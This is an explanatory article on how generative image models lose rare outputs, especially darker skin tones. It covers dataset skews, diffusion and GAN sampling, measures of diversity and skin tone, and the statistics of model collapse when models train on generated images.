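# Loss of rare outputs in generative image models and its effect on minority skin tones

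## Rare images, image generators and model versions

A generative image model learns from a large collection of images and produces new ones, usually from a written prompt. Such models tend to reproduce what was common in the collection. Rarer kinds of image appear less often than their share of the collection would warrant, or look more alike, and some stop appearing. Because the models also generate images of people, this loss affects who appears in them. Skin tone is convenient for studying the loss because software can measure it from the pixels, and because several of the best-known image collections contain far more light-skinned than dark-skinned people.

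### The tail of a distribution

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 photographs of faces, and 1,000 of them (10%) show a person with dark skin. The data distribution is how often each kind of image occurs in the dataset, including every skin tone, age, pose, hat and kind of lighting, and every combination of these. The tail of the distribution consists of the rare kinds of image. It has no sharp border, but dark skin at 10% lies near its edge, and combinations of dark skin with other features lie deeper in it. For example, if 5% of the people wear a hat, and hats are equally common at every skin tone, only 50 photographs show a dark-skinned person in a hat.

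A model that had learned this distribution perfectly would draw a dark-skinned person in one image out of ten on average. A user who asks it for 20 images still has a 12% chance of getting no dark-skinned person (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). For a category that makes up 1% of the data, the chance of getting none in 20 images is 82%. The absence of a category from a small batch of images is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost part of the tail.

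### Rare in the data, rare in the world

Dark skin in the example is a rare category, a labelled kind of image with a low frequency in one particular dataset. A minority sample is a single image whose features are rare in the dataset. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) defines minority samples as those in low-density regions of the data. Its examples from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are people with eyeglasses and people with hats. People who wear glasses are not a minority group, which is a social term for a population that is small, or in a weak position, in a given society. Whether pictures of a minority group are also minority samples depends on who collected the pictures and where.

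Dark skin may be a majority trait worldwide, though it is a minority trait in the United States. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026) estimate that 52% of the world's people have one of the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin by its reaction to sunlight. They took the skin types that an earlier study of 3,386 adults had recorded for each racial group and weighted them by the populations of the world's regions. The estimate is rough because, as they point out, no representative global survey exists. For the United States, they use a national survey's figure of 12.6% for the same two types.

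People with darker skin make up a smaller share of image datasets than of the world estimate. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to label the people in nearly 19,000 images from Google Conceptual Captions, which was collected automatically from the web. The annotators placed 15.7% of the people in the three darker Fitzpatrick types. In MSCOCO, an older, manually annotated collection, the figure was 8.1%, close to the 10% in the running example. Both counts include type IV, which Goyal and colleagues class as medium, so the percentages understate the gap from the world estimate.

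The share of dark skin in a dataset also depends on what is measured. Many face generators have been trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, had annotators classify 1,000 of its images by race, which gave 69% white and 4% Black. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measured skin colour instead. They called a face dark if its lightness, L*, fell below 60 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and by that rule 33.7% of FFHQ is dark. The two results are compatible because many people who are not Black have skin below that threshold. A light-skinned person in shadow may also fall below it, since the method measures skin as it appears in the photograph. Faces that are both dark and yellowish make up only 4.7% of the set.

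The relevant collection for Stable Diffusion, the family of models that much of the research examines, is LAION-5B, which contains about five billion captioned images from the web. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million of its links, recovered 464,161 images and found 79,902 usable faces. Two automatic classifiers labelled 50 to 60% of the faces White, and both found Black, Indian and Latino people under-represented. The classifiers disagreed about Asian and Middle Eastern people, and on its own benchmark one of them correctly labels 94% of White faces but only 75% of others. The finding of a White majority is therefore more reliable than any of the small percentages. The audit used a cleaned version of LAION-5B released in 2024, after the first Stable Diffusion models.

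*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) audits an earlier and smaller LAION collection and finds that Southeast Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people appear in only a small fraction of images. However, its automatic labels also mark more than half of all the people as unclear with respect to race. Percentages by race therefore describe only the people whom a classifier could label, who may be fewer than half of those pictured.

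### How a model draws an image

Most of the research uses two designs. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of training images and generated ones and classifies each as real or generated, while training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator mistake its images for real ones. This process doesn't directly require the generator to cover the whole dataset, so it can do well by producing convincing images of only the common kinds. When some kinds of image in the training data are missing from the generator's output, researchers call this mode collapse. Many face GANs take no prompt and generate each new face from a new set of random numbers.

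A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each photograph x₀ with random noise ε at some strength t:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t falls from nearly 1, where the photograph is almost intact, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The network takes x_t as input and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a clean picture is left.

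Individual denoising steps put rare images at a disadvantage. When the noise is strong, many different photographs could lie beneath it, and the best single guess is an average of them, weighted toward common images. Um and colleagues added heavy noise to CelebA portraits and had a diffusion model restore them in one step. The model recovered the pose and gender of typical faces, but in unusual faces it replaced the distinctive features with common ones. Finished pictures need not lose rare features in this way, because a normal run takes many steps and adds fresh noise along the way, and in theory its results follow the frequencies of the training data. A perfect diffusion model of the example dataset would draw dark skin one time in ten. If a real model draws it less often, something other than this averaging must account for the difference.

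In a text-to-image model, another network called the text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide each denoising step. The user can usually control how strongly the prompt influences the image by changing a number called the guidance scale.

With prompts there are two distributions to keep apart: that of the images for one prompt, and that of the images over all the prompts people enter. The overall frequency of dark skin is a weighted average,

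P(dark) = Σ P(prompt) × P(dark | prompt),

where the sum runs over all prompts. Suppose users enter ten prompts equally often, nine of which always yield light-skinned people while one, say for a street scene in Lagos, always yields dark-skinned people. Over all prompts, dark skin appears in 10% of images, exactly as in the example dataset. Yet no single prompt gives any mixture. The overall figure also depends on what users ask for, so it can change while the model stays the same.

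### Training rounds and releases

The question whether the loss grows "from one version to the next" has two meanings. In one, a version is a round of recursive training, in which researchers train a model on photographs, train a second model wholly or partly on the first model's images, and so on. The degradation this can cause is called model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one definition, the tail disappears and the model can handle only common cases. In another, variation of every kind shrinks towards zero. In a third, whole clusters of similar images vanish or blur into each other, which resembles mode collapse but develops over several rounds. The first definition matters most for rare images, and the tail can disappear while the common images still look varied.

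"Version" can also mean a release, a model that a developer publishes under a new number. Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are public, so researchers can run old and new releases side by side and compare them. The main releases are listed below.

| Release | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | August 2022 | First public release |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Minor improvements |
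| 2.0 | November 2022 | New training from scratch, new text encoder, stricter filter against adult content |
| 2.1 | 7 December 2022 | Further training of 2.0 with a looser filter |
| SDXL 1.0 | 26 July 2023 | Much larger network, two text encoders |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | New architecture |
| 3.5 | October 2024 | Several models of different sizes |

A new release of Stable Diffusion can start from the weights of an older one, as 2.1 did from 2.0, without training on any images the older one generated. A series of releases is therefore not the same as a series of training rounds in which each model learns from the previous model's output. The version numbers also don't always show which release a model was built from, since version 1.5 continued from 1.2, not 1.4. Generated images could still have entered the training data through the web, which is more plausible for later releases than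 for the first. However, the developer, Stability AI, does not describe any deliberate training on earlier models' output in its announcements of these models.

Releases also change several things at once. Stability AI explains in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter for version 2.0 had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so version 2.1 used a looser one. SDXL brought a bigger network, new text encoders and a new way of handling image sizes and cropping. Users also voted on images from experimental models during its development, according to Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0*, although the company does not state there that it trained on the votes. A difference in skin tones between 2.1 and SDXL could have one or more of these causes.

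### Share and range

Rare groups can become less represented if their share falls or if the range of skin tones narrows. The share of a group, or of a band of skin tones, is the fraction of generated people in it. The range is how much skin tone varies among the people generated, for one prompt or overall. To illustrate, we can take 100 faces from the example dataset and 100 from each of three imaginary models, and count a face as dark if its L* is below 60.

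| | Dark faces out of 100 | L* of darkest and lightest face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 10 | 30 and 80 | 50 |
| Model A | 10 | 55 and 72 | 17 |
| Model B | 5 | 30 and 80 | 50 |
| Model C | 100 | 46 and 54 | 8 |

Model A keeps the share of dark skin but loses about two thirds of the range, because its dark faces are only just dark and its light faces are all similar. Model B halves the share but keeps the range. Range is a crude measure because it depends only on the lightest and darkest faces, and a standard deviation would probably show some loss for Model B too. Model C would do best in a simple count of dark-skinned people, but it generates everybody with nearly the same skin tone.

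Something like a mild form of model C does occur. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL on prompts about people with stigmatised identities, and found that XL's skin tones were darker on average but less varied. The same distinction, between the share of darker skin tones and the range of tones, applies to developers' promises. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* advertises "different skin tones and features" without elaborate prompts, which could refer to either the share or the range. It separately warns of more variation between images for the same prompt, but this covers variation of any kind. The company gives no measurements for either claim.

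### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the loss, and more than one of them may hold at once.

- Training on generated images: models increasingly learn from pictures that earlier models made, and each training round drops some rare images that the next round has no means of recovering.
- Scarce and filtered data: the datasets contain few pictures of dark-skinned people to begin with, and the filters that developers apply remove some of those.
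- Sampling methods: the model has learned the rare images, but settings such as a high guidance scale buy cleaner pictures at the price of variety and push the output towards the common kinds.
- Optimisation for human preference: developers tune their models towards images that score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which pictures people will like, and those scores favour a narrow set of faces.

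## How lost diversity and skin tone are measured

Some measures of diversity compare whole images, including backgrounds, poses and lighting, while others record only the skin colour or apparent race of the people shown. Whole-image measures are standard in research on image generators, but a model can score well on them even when it generates many fewer dark-skinned people than before.

### General measures of variety

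Most general measures begin by passing each image through a neural network already trained for another task. The network outputs a list of numbers, called features, and similar images should get similar lists. Researchers can then treat each image as a point in a space with many dimensions and use the distance between two points to represent how different the images are.

Precision and recall compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Precision is the fraction of generated images that lie in the region occupied by the real images, and it measures realism. Recall is the fraction of real images that lie in the region occupied by the generated ones, and it measures variety. In the usual version, software draws a sphere around each generated image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3 or 5. Then

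recall = (real images inside at least one sphere) / (all real images).

A model that generates only convincing portraits of young, light-skinned men has high precision and low recall. But recall is not very sensitive to the loss of small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the real images and the model stops generating it, recall falls by at most 0.02. If the model generates the group less often, recall may not fall at all, because a few generated images can be enough to cover the region that the group's real images occupy.

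Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of measures of this type on artificial data where the right answer was known. In one test, the real data had ten clusters and the generated data lost nine of them, either one at a time or with all nine shrinking gradually together. Every measure failed many of the tests, though some of the failures are open to dispute. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a new measure of variety whose score drops when a model adds invented clusters to the five real ones. The test counts this drop as a failure, but the paper argues that it is correct because the total is fixed at 1,000 points, so every invented point leaves one fewer for the real clusters.

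Average pairwise similarity needs no real images, and it works for a single prompt. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, generated ten images for each prompt and averaged the similarity of every pair:

similarity = 1/(N² − N) · Σ S(f(Yᵢ), f(Yⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j.

N is the number of images, f(Yᵢ) is the feature list of image i, and S is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A high average means little variety. The recall figures in the same study pool images from all prompts, so the two measures can disagree. If a model repeats one face within each prompt but changes the face between prompts, recall could be high, while pairwise similarity would show the repetition.

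The Vendi score turns the similarities into an effective number of different images. To compute it, one writes the similarities of all n images into an n × n table with 1s on the diagonal, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ. These add up to 1 and describe how the set is spread over independent directions of variation. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

For n identical images the score is 1, and for n images with nothing in common it is n.

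A simple case shows how the three measures change as a group shrinks. Suppose there are only two kinds of image, and the rare kind makes up 10% of the real data. Images of the same kind are identical, and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.

| Rare kind in the model's output | Recall | Average pairwise similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
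| 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recall stays the same even when the group loses four fifths of its share. The other two measures change, but only because nothing else varies here. In real output, more varied backgrounds could easily offset the effect of lost skin tones on those two measures.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It takes its features from Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and summarises each set of images by the mean μ and the covariance C of its features. The covariance records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For real images r and generated images g,

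FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2√(C_r C_g)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. The first term grows when the averages differ, and the second when the spreads differ.

The FID's comparison of means and covariances would be complete if the features followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which those two statistics fully describe. For other distributions, it can miss the loss of a small group. In a simple example, skin lightness, L*, is the only feature. The real set contains 98 faces with an L* of 65 and two with an L* of 30. In the generated set, half of the faces have an L* of 59.4 and half have an L* of 69.2. Both sets have a mean of 64.3 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so the FID is zero even though the generated set has no faces with an L* near 30.

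FID also combines realism and variety into one number, so sharper images can offset missing people in the score. Its features come from a task in which skin colour hardly matters. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) gives four examples in which a generator with mode collapse scored better than one with diverse images when FID was computed separately for each class of image. Features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, revealed the collapse. FID is also inaccurate on small sets of images, so *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026), a study of synthetic protest pictures, uses 50,000.

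People judge diversity poorly when they aren't told what kind of diversity to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed annotators two sets of eight images and asked which was more diverse. The annotators were right 27% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Accuracy rose to 53% when the question named an attribute, such as the material of a chair, and to 78% when annotators first had to count the different kinds in each set. The Vendi score agreed with these human judgments in about 65% of comparisons, and in 80% when the two models differed more clearly. The prompts covered food, nature and objects, so the figures may not carry over to faces. Counting kinds also doesn't show how common each kind is, since one dark-skinned person among eight adds as much to the count as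 four would. Still, the results are a good reason to measure skin tone directly.

### Scales for skin tone

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed his scale to set doses of ultraviolet light for treatment. It had four types for white skin before he extended it to six, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. A photograph doesn't show how a person's skin reacts to the sun, so annotators who assign Fitzpatrick types to images are judging colour instead. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, avoids this problem by having annotators compare the person in the image with ten colour samples, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

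The ten steps of the Monk scale are hard to tell apart. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), 60 people rated photographs from a reference set with known Monk values. They were off by 1.46 steps on average and chose the right one of three broad bands 59% of the time. The AI model GPT-5 mini was off by 0.93 steps on average and chose the right band 81% of the time. In *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025), six annotators using scales of 10 and 36 steps reached a valid consensus on fewer than 30% of images.

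Software can instead compute a number from the pixels. It first converts their colours to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally large to people. CIELAB has three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle combines two of them:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180°/π.

The angle is high for light skin and negative for very dark skin. A common conversion treats angles above 28° as Fitzpatrick types I to III. The angle leaves out a*, so two skins that differ only in redness get the same value. Thong and colleagues therefore replaced it with two numbers, L* and the hue angle h* = arctan(b*/a*), which is low for reddish skin and high for yellowish skin.

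Their method has five steps.

1. A person or a segmentation network marks which pixels show skin.
2. The software converts those pixels to CIELAB and computes L* and h* for each.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the pixels into five groups of similar colour. For each group the software takes the most common value of L* and of h*.
4. It discards the two groups with the lowest L*, which often contain shadow or facial hair, and averages the other three, weighted by their number of pixels.
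5. It reports one L* and one h* for the face. An L* of 60 separates light from dark, as before. A hue angle above 55° counts as yellow and anything lower as red.

The choice of which groups to average in step 4 can determine whether a face counts as light or dark. For example, a face with one side in shadow might have five groups with L* values of 68, 63, 57, 45 and 32, containing 25%, 20%, 15%, 30% and 10% of the skin pixels. The three lightest groups average 63.6, so the face counts as light. Wilson and colleagues follow the same method but describe averaging the three largest groups, which here gives 57.5, so the face counts as dark. If their code matches their description, their figures are not strictly comparable with those of Thong and colleagues, though comparisons within either study are unaffected.

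### Colour difference, with a worked example

A cut-off sorts faces into categories, but it can't show how different two faces look. The colour difference ΔE can. In its simplest form it is the straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²).

Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, analysed over 14,000 instrument readings of skin colour from people in eight ethnic groups. The table gives the average colours of four of these groups as real examples, and adds the two angles and the categories that follow from them.

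| Group average | L* | a* | b* | ITA | Hue angle | Category by the cut-offs of 60 and 55° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 61.2 | 11.0 | 14.7 | 37° | 53° | light, red |
| Chinese | 59.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 | 30° | 59° | dark, yellow |
| South Asian (Pakistani) | 52.7 | 10.4 | 17.9 | 9° | 60° | dark, yellow |
| African | 39.6 | 10.2 | 14.4 | −36° | 55° | dark, red |

The Caucasian and Chinese averages are √(1.4² + 0.9² + 2.0²) = 2.6 apart and look nearly alike, yet they fall on opposite sides of both cut-offs. The typology angle classifies both averages as light. The South Asian and African averages both count as dark, but they are √(13.1² + 0.2² + 3.5²) = 13.6 apart, a difference that is easy to see. If a model replaced all its very dark skin with medium brown, the share of faces counted as dark by this rule would stay the same.

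Wilson and colleagues use CIEDE2000, a formula that corrects for colours where CIELAB distances don't match what people see. For skin it usually gives somewhat smaller values, giving 2.2 and 12.8 for the two pairs above. Wilson and colleagues treat a ΔE below 5 as very similar or indistinguishable, a threshold they take from *Validating a Novel Device to Improve Skin Color Matching for Face Transplants* (Gornitsky, Saleh and colleagues, 2022). This limit is generous, and "similar" describes a ΔE of 5 better than "indistinguishable" does. Lu, Xiao and colleagues cite research on facial prostheses in which half of observers could detect a straight-line difference of 1.1 on lighter skin and 1.6 on darker skin. Half still found a difference of 3.0 on lighter skin and 4.4 on darker skin acceptable.

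Wilson and colleagues measure how far each image lies from the average colour for its prompt, then average those distances. Two faces that each lie 4.9 from the average, in opposite directions, differ from each other by nearly 10, so a prompt can score below 5 and still contain faces that viewers would easily tell apart. For comparison, the readings in the skin archive lie on average between 5.1 (Japanese) and 6.9 (African) from the mean of their own group. These figures use the straight-line formula and include several parts of the body. A score near 5 therefore means roughly as much variety as within a single ethnic group.

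### Counting people by race

Many studies count racial groups instead of measuring colour. A program finds each face, and a classifier trained on labelled photographs assigns it to a group. If the true share of a group is p, the classifier recognises a fraction s of its members, and it wrongly assigns a fraction e of everyone else to the group, then

observed share = s·p + e·(1 − p).

Suppose s is 75% and e is 6%, in line with the accuracy Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report for one such classifier. A group with a true share of 10% then appears to have 12.9%. If the model stops drawing the group altogether, the classifier still assigns 6% of faces to it. Such errors can hide the complete loss of a small group, and they make any partial loss look smaller than it is. Researchers can solve the equation for p, but only if they know s and e for generated faces, and the published rates usually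 come from real faces.

The errors can also depend on skin tone. Thong and colleagues used a generator to lighten or darken the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits and ran gender classifiers on the results. For one classifier, FairFace, accuracy on men fell from 92.9% to 87.6% when the skin was lighter and rose to 96.6% when it was darker, because it tends to label lighter faces as women. If a new image model generates lighter-skinned people than an old one, FairFace will label more of them as women even if nothing else has changed.

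Race is a poor stand-in for skin tone. Lu, Xiao and colleagues compared skin colour readings between every pair of ethnic groups. In the median comparison, 89% of one group's readings had a near-identical match (ΔE below 2) in the other. Faces alone would probably overlap less, since the readings include palms and inner arms, but the overlap is too large to settle a question about skin tone with a count by race.

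### Choosing a baseline

The share of pictures that show a given skin tone means little without another number to compare it with. In a hypothetical example, 12% of a model's pictures of surgeons show dark skin.

| Baseline | Dark skin in the baseline | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images captioned "surgeon" | 8% | Too much dark skin |
| Surgeons in the country | 12% | Accurate |
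| The country's population | 20% | Too little dark skin |

These baselines answer different questions, so none of them is wrong. Only a comparison with the training data shows whether a model loses the tail of that data. A comparison with the workforce shows whether the pictures match the profession as it is. A comparison with the population treats the workforce's own imbalance as something a model shouldn't repeat.

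The choice of baseline also affects how real results are interpreted. Thong and colleagues generated 10,000 faces each with a GAN and a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits. By their cut-off, 33.5% and 34.7% of the faces were dark, respectively, compared with 33.7% in the training data. Even dark, yellowish faces, the rarest of their four categories, kept their share of just under 5%. Measured against the training data, the models lost almost no diversity in skin tone, although they also reproduced the collection's skew towards light and reddish skin. This suggests that GANs and diffusion models do not necessarily lose skin tones when generating faces without a prompt, at least when skin tone is measured this coarsely.

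Whether a generator appears to produce a wider or narrower range of skin colour than real photographs can also depend on which photographs are used for comparison. Wilson and colleagues found that the hue angle varies 36% more in SDXL's images than in the Chicago Face Database, but 46 to 56% less than in two larger collections. The Chicago database holds studio portraits of 739 people under controlled lighting, so much of its uniformity may come from the studio conditions. In web photographs, some of the variation in skin colour comes from differences in lighting, which should be smaller in images from a generator told to use daylight and a neutral background, as in this study. Both comparisons therefore mix differences between people with differences in how the images were lit.

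Maurya and colleagues avoid needing an outside baseline by comparing prompts that differ by one word. They asked three commercial generators for portraits of people in 210 occupations, each from either a "high" or a "low" income family. Skin in the lighter half of the Monk scale appeared in 96% of the high-income portraits and 69% of the low-income ones. This difference shows that the models associate income with skin tone, whatever the right share may be, but not whether either figure is lower than the training data would warrant.

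### Lighting, software and sample size

Lighting is probably the largest source of error in pixel-based measures. When Thong and colleagues relit portraits by computer, L* changed by up to 6 points for the same person, while the hue angle stayed stable. The L* values of FFHQ roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, so if every portrait were 6 points darker, the share of faces below the cut-off for dark skin would rise from 34% to about 53%. A new model release that tends to produce dim, cinematic lighting could therefore appear to generate more dark-skinned people without doing so. In Lu's *TrueSkin*, a method based on the typology angle identified the correct skin tone out of six only 25% of the time on photographs with deliberately difficult lighting.

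Instruments applied directly to skin also give conflicting readings. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device gave nearly the same reading on repeat measurements, and the two ranked people similarly. But the typology angles from one were on average 36° lower than those from the other, enough to move a person across several skin types. Researchers can therefore put more trust in a difference between two image models measured the same way than in any absolute value.

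Software trained on photographs can also distort these measurements. Wilson and colleagues located skin with a network trained on celebrity portraits, and discarded images in which it found skin on less than 10% of the area. If such a network misses dark skin more often than light skin, the discarded images will disproportionately show dark skin, and the remaining ones will understate both the share of dark skin and the range of skin tones. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their study, which tested GPT-5 mini on images of real people and then used it to rate generated ones.

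Averages can hide the loss of the darkest faces even when every measurement is correct. In the FID example, the two sets of faces have the same mean and standard deviation of L*. Counting faces with L* below 60 is more misleading, because the share rises from 2% to 50% as the darkest faces disappear. Pooling prompts can also hide a loss, as in the earlier example of ten prompts. A histogram of L* for each prompt, or the L* value below which the darkest 5% of faces fall, would show these losses.

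Small batches can miss a group by chance, as in the earlier case of 20 images. A group with a share p is absent from n images with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Wilson and colleagues generated 50 images for each prompt, so a group with a 2% share would be absent from a set with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If a model drew the group 2% of the time for each of their 93 stigmatised identities, about 34 of the 93 sets would contain nobody from it. A set of 50 images with nobody from the group is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. It takes 149 images to have a 95% chance of seeing a 2% group at least once. A study needs about 2,300 images from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the group's share from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level.

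## The case that training on generated images removes rare groups

If a batch of 50 generated images happens to include nobody from a small group, the model can still draw that group, and a researcher can generate another batch. But if those 50 images are used as the training data for a new model, the gap can become permanent, because the new model has no pictures of the group to learn from.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, make the general argument that training models on the output of earlier models irreversibly removes the tail of the original distribution. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, reach similar conclusions for image generators. They also stress a second cause, which is that people prefer cleaner pictures and the methods that produce them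 reduce variety.

Together, the two papers make the case that image models lose rare groups when each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's images and that sample favours typical, good-looking pictures. Each round removes some of the rare images, and further training on generated images alone can't restore them. This can happen without prejudice or a flaw in one particular design. The people most at risk are those who appeared least in the original photographs.

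### How the loop loses images

The earlier example dataset of 10,000 photographs contained 50 dark-skinned people in hats. In a closed loop, their number could change as follows.

1. The first model learns from the photographs. Suppose it learns their distribution perfectly.
2. It generates 10,000 images for the second model. The expected number of dark-skinned people in hats is still 50, but the actual number varies by about 7 either way, so it might be 43.
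3. The second model learns the new frequency. Its own output varies around 43, not 50.
4. The number continues to wander from round to round. If it ever reaches zero, it stays there, because all new training images come from the previous model.

Shumailov and colleagues refer to this as statistical error and regard it as the main cause of collapse. It would vanish if every model learned from infinitely many images. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk whose steps get shorter as the sample size grows.

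Two other errors can add to it. An expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, if skin lightness in a dataset had two peaks and the model could represent only a single bell curve, it would generate too many medium tones no matter how many photographs it learned from. An approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model. The errors can offset one another, but Shumailov and colleagues expect them to accumulate more often than not. They define early collapse as the stage when the model loses information about the tail, and late collapse as the stage when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

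The main experiments in their paper used text. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Over the rounds, the text shifted towards sequences that the original model was likely to produce, mixed with errors that it would never have produced. In their discussion, they write that low-probability events are "often relevant to marginalized groups", but they did not test this.

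Datasets used to train image models already contain some generated images. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from StyleGAN, DALL-E and other generators in LAION-5B, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. They give examples but don't estimate how common such pictures are.

### Chance and the range of skin tones

The effect of chance on range is easiest to calculate for a bell curve. Suppose skin lightness, L*, has variance σ², and each "model" is just a mean and a variance fitted to N faces from the model before it. The usual maximum-likelihood fit gives the variance

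s² = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where xᵢ is the lightness of one face and x̄ is the sample average. The true mean is μ. If the formula used μ in place of x̄, its expected value would be exactly σ². But x̄ sits at the centre of the sampled faces, so the squared distances from it are smaller. The difference is the squared error of x̄ itself, which averages σ²/N. Therefore

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/N = σ² · (1 − 1/N),

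and after k rounds the expected variance is σ² · (1 − 1/N)ᵏ.

In FFHQ, L* has a standard deviation of about 12. With 100 faces per round, the expected variance would fall to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds, equivalent to a standard deviation of 7.3. With 70,000 faces per round, the number in FFHQ, the standard deviation would still be 11.99 after 100 rounds. Halving the variance would take about 48,500 rounds.

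Statisticians often estimate variance by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, which keeps the expected variance constant from round to round. Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. both prove that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original. After many rounds, nearly every chain of models has a tiny variance, while a few have a very large one, which keeps the average from falling. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that this takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round.

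### Chance and the share of a group

If a group has share p, its number of members in a sample of N images follows a binomial distribution, so its expected share in the next round is exactly p. The chance that the group vanishes from the sample is (1 − p)ᴺ, which depends almost entirely on the expected number of members, pN. The group vanishes 37% of the time if that number is one, and about 0.004% of the time if it is ten.

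A group's expected share can stay at p even as the group disappears from some chains, because gains in other chains balance the losses. Chance alone doesn't raise or lower the share on average, but a small group is more likely to disappear because it starts closer to zero. If the loop runs long enough, every chain ends with only one kind of image, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. A group that starts at 10% disappears in 90% of the chains and makes up every image in the other 10%, so its average share across all chains is still 10%.

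Suresh and colleagues also worked out the speed of this loss. If the original dataset contains c examples of some kind, the chance that the loop has lost it by round k is at most

exp(−c · gₖ),

where gₖ lies between 1/k and 3/k and is close to 2/k when k is large. For the 50 dark-skinned people in hats, the chance of loss is at most 0.02% after 10 rounds and 38% after 100. For the whole group of 1,000 dark-skinned people, it takes about 2,900 rounds for the bound to reach 50%.

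These results imply that repeated training on generated images can quickly remove very rare combinations, such as those with one or two examples in the dataset, and a large dataset contains many of them. But chance alone can't plausibly remove a group with thousands or millions of examples within the number of rounds that any developer is likely to run.

### Selection within the loop

People who generate images usually discard failures, publish their favourites and use settings that give cleaner but less varied pictures. If these choices reduce the share of dark-skinned people in the images that later models train on, each round of training will tend to reduce it further.

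Suppose each image of a dark-skinned person is only 80% as likely to survive as any other image. Each round then multiplies the group's odds, p/(1 − p), by 0.8:

odds after k rounds = 0.8ᵏ · p/(1 − p).

A group that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The table shows what happens if chance plays no part.

| Round | Odds | Share | Expected number in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 10% | 1,000 |
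| 1 | 0.089 | 8.2% | 816 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 3.5% | 351 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 1.2% | 118 |
| 20 | 0.0013 | 0.13% | 13 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so selection matters more than chance in very large datasets. In one round, chance moves a 10% share by a typical amount of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 images and 0.0004 points for five billion. Selection lowers the share by 1.8 points in both cases. Chance also moves the share up as often as down, so its effects partly cancel over several rounds, while those of selection accumulate. After selection has reduced the group to a dozen images, though, chance can easily remove the rest.

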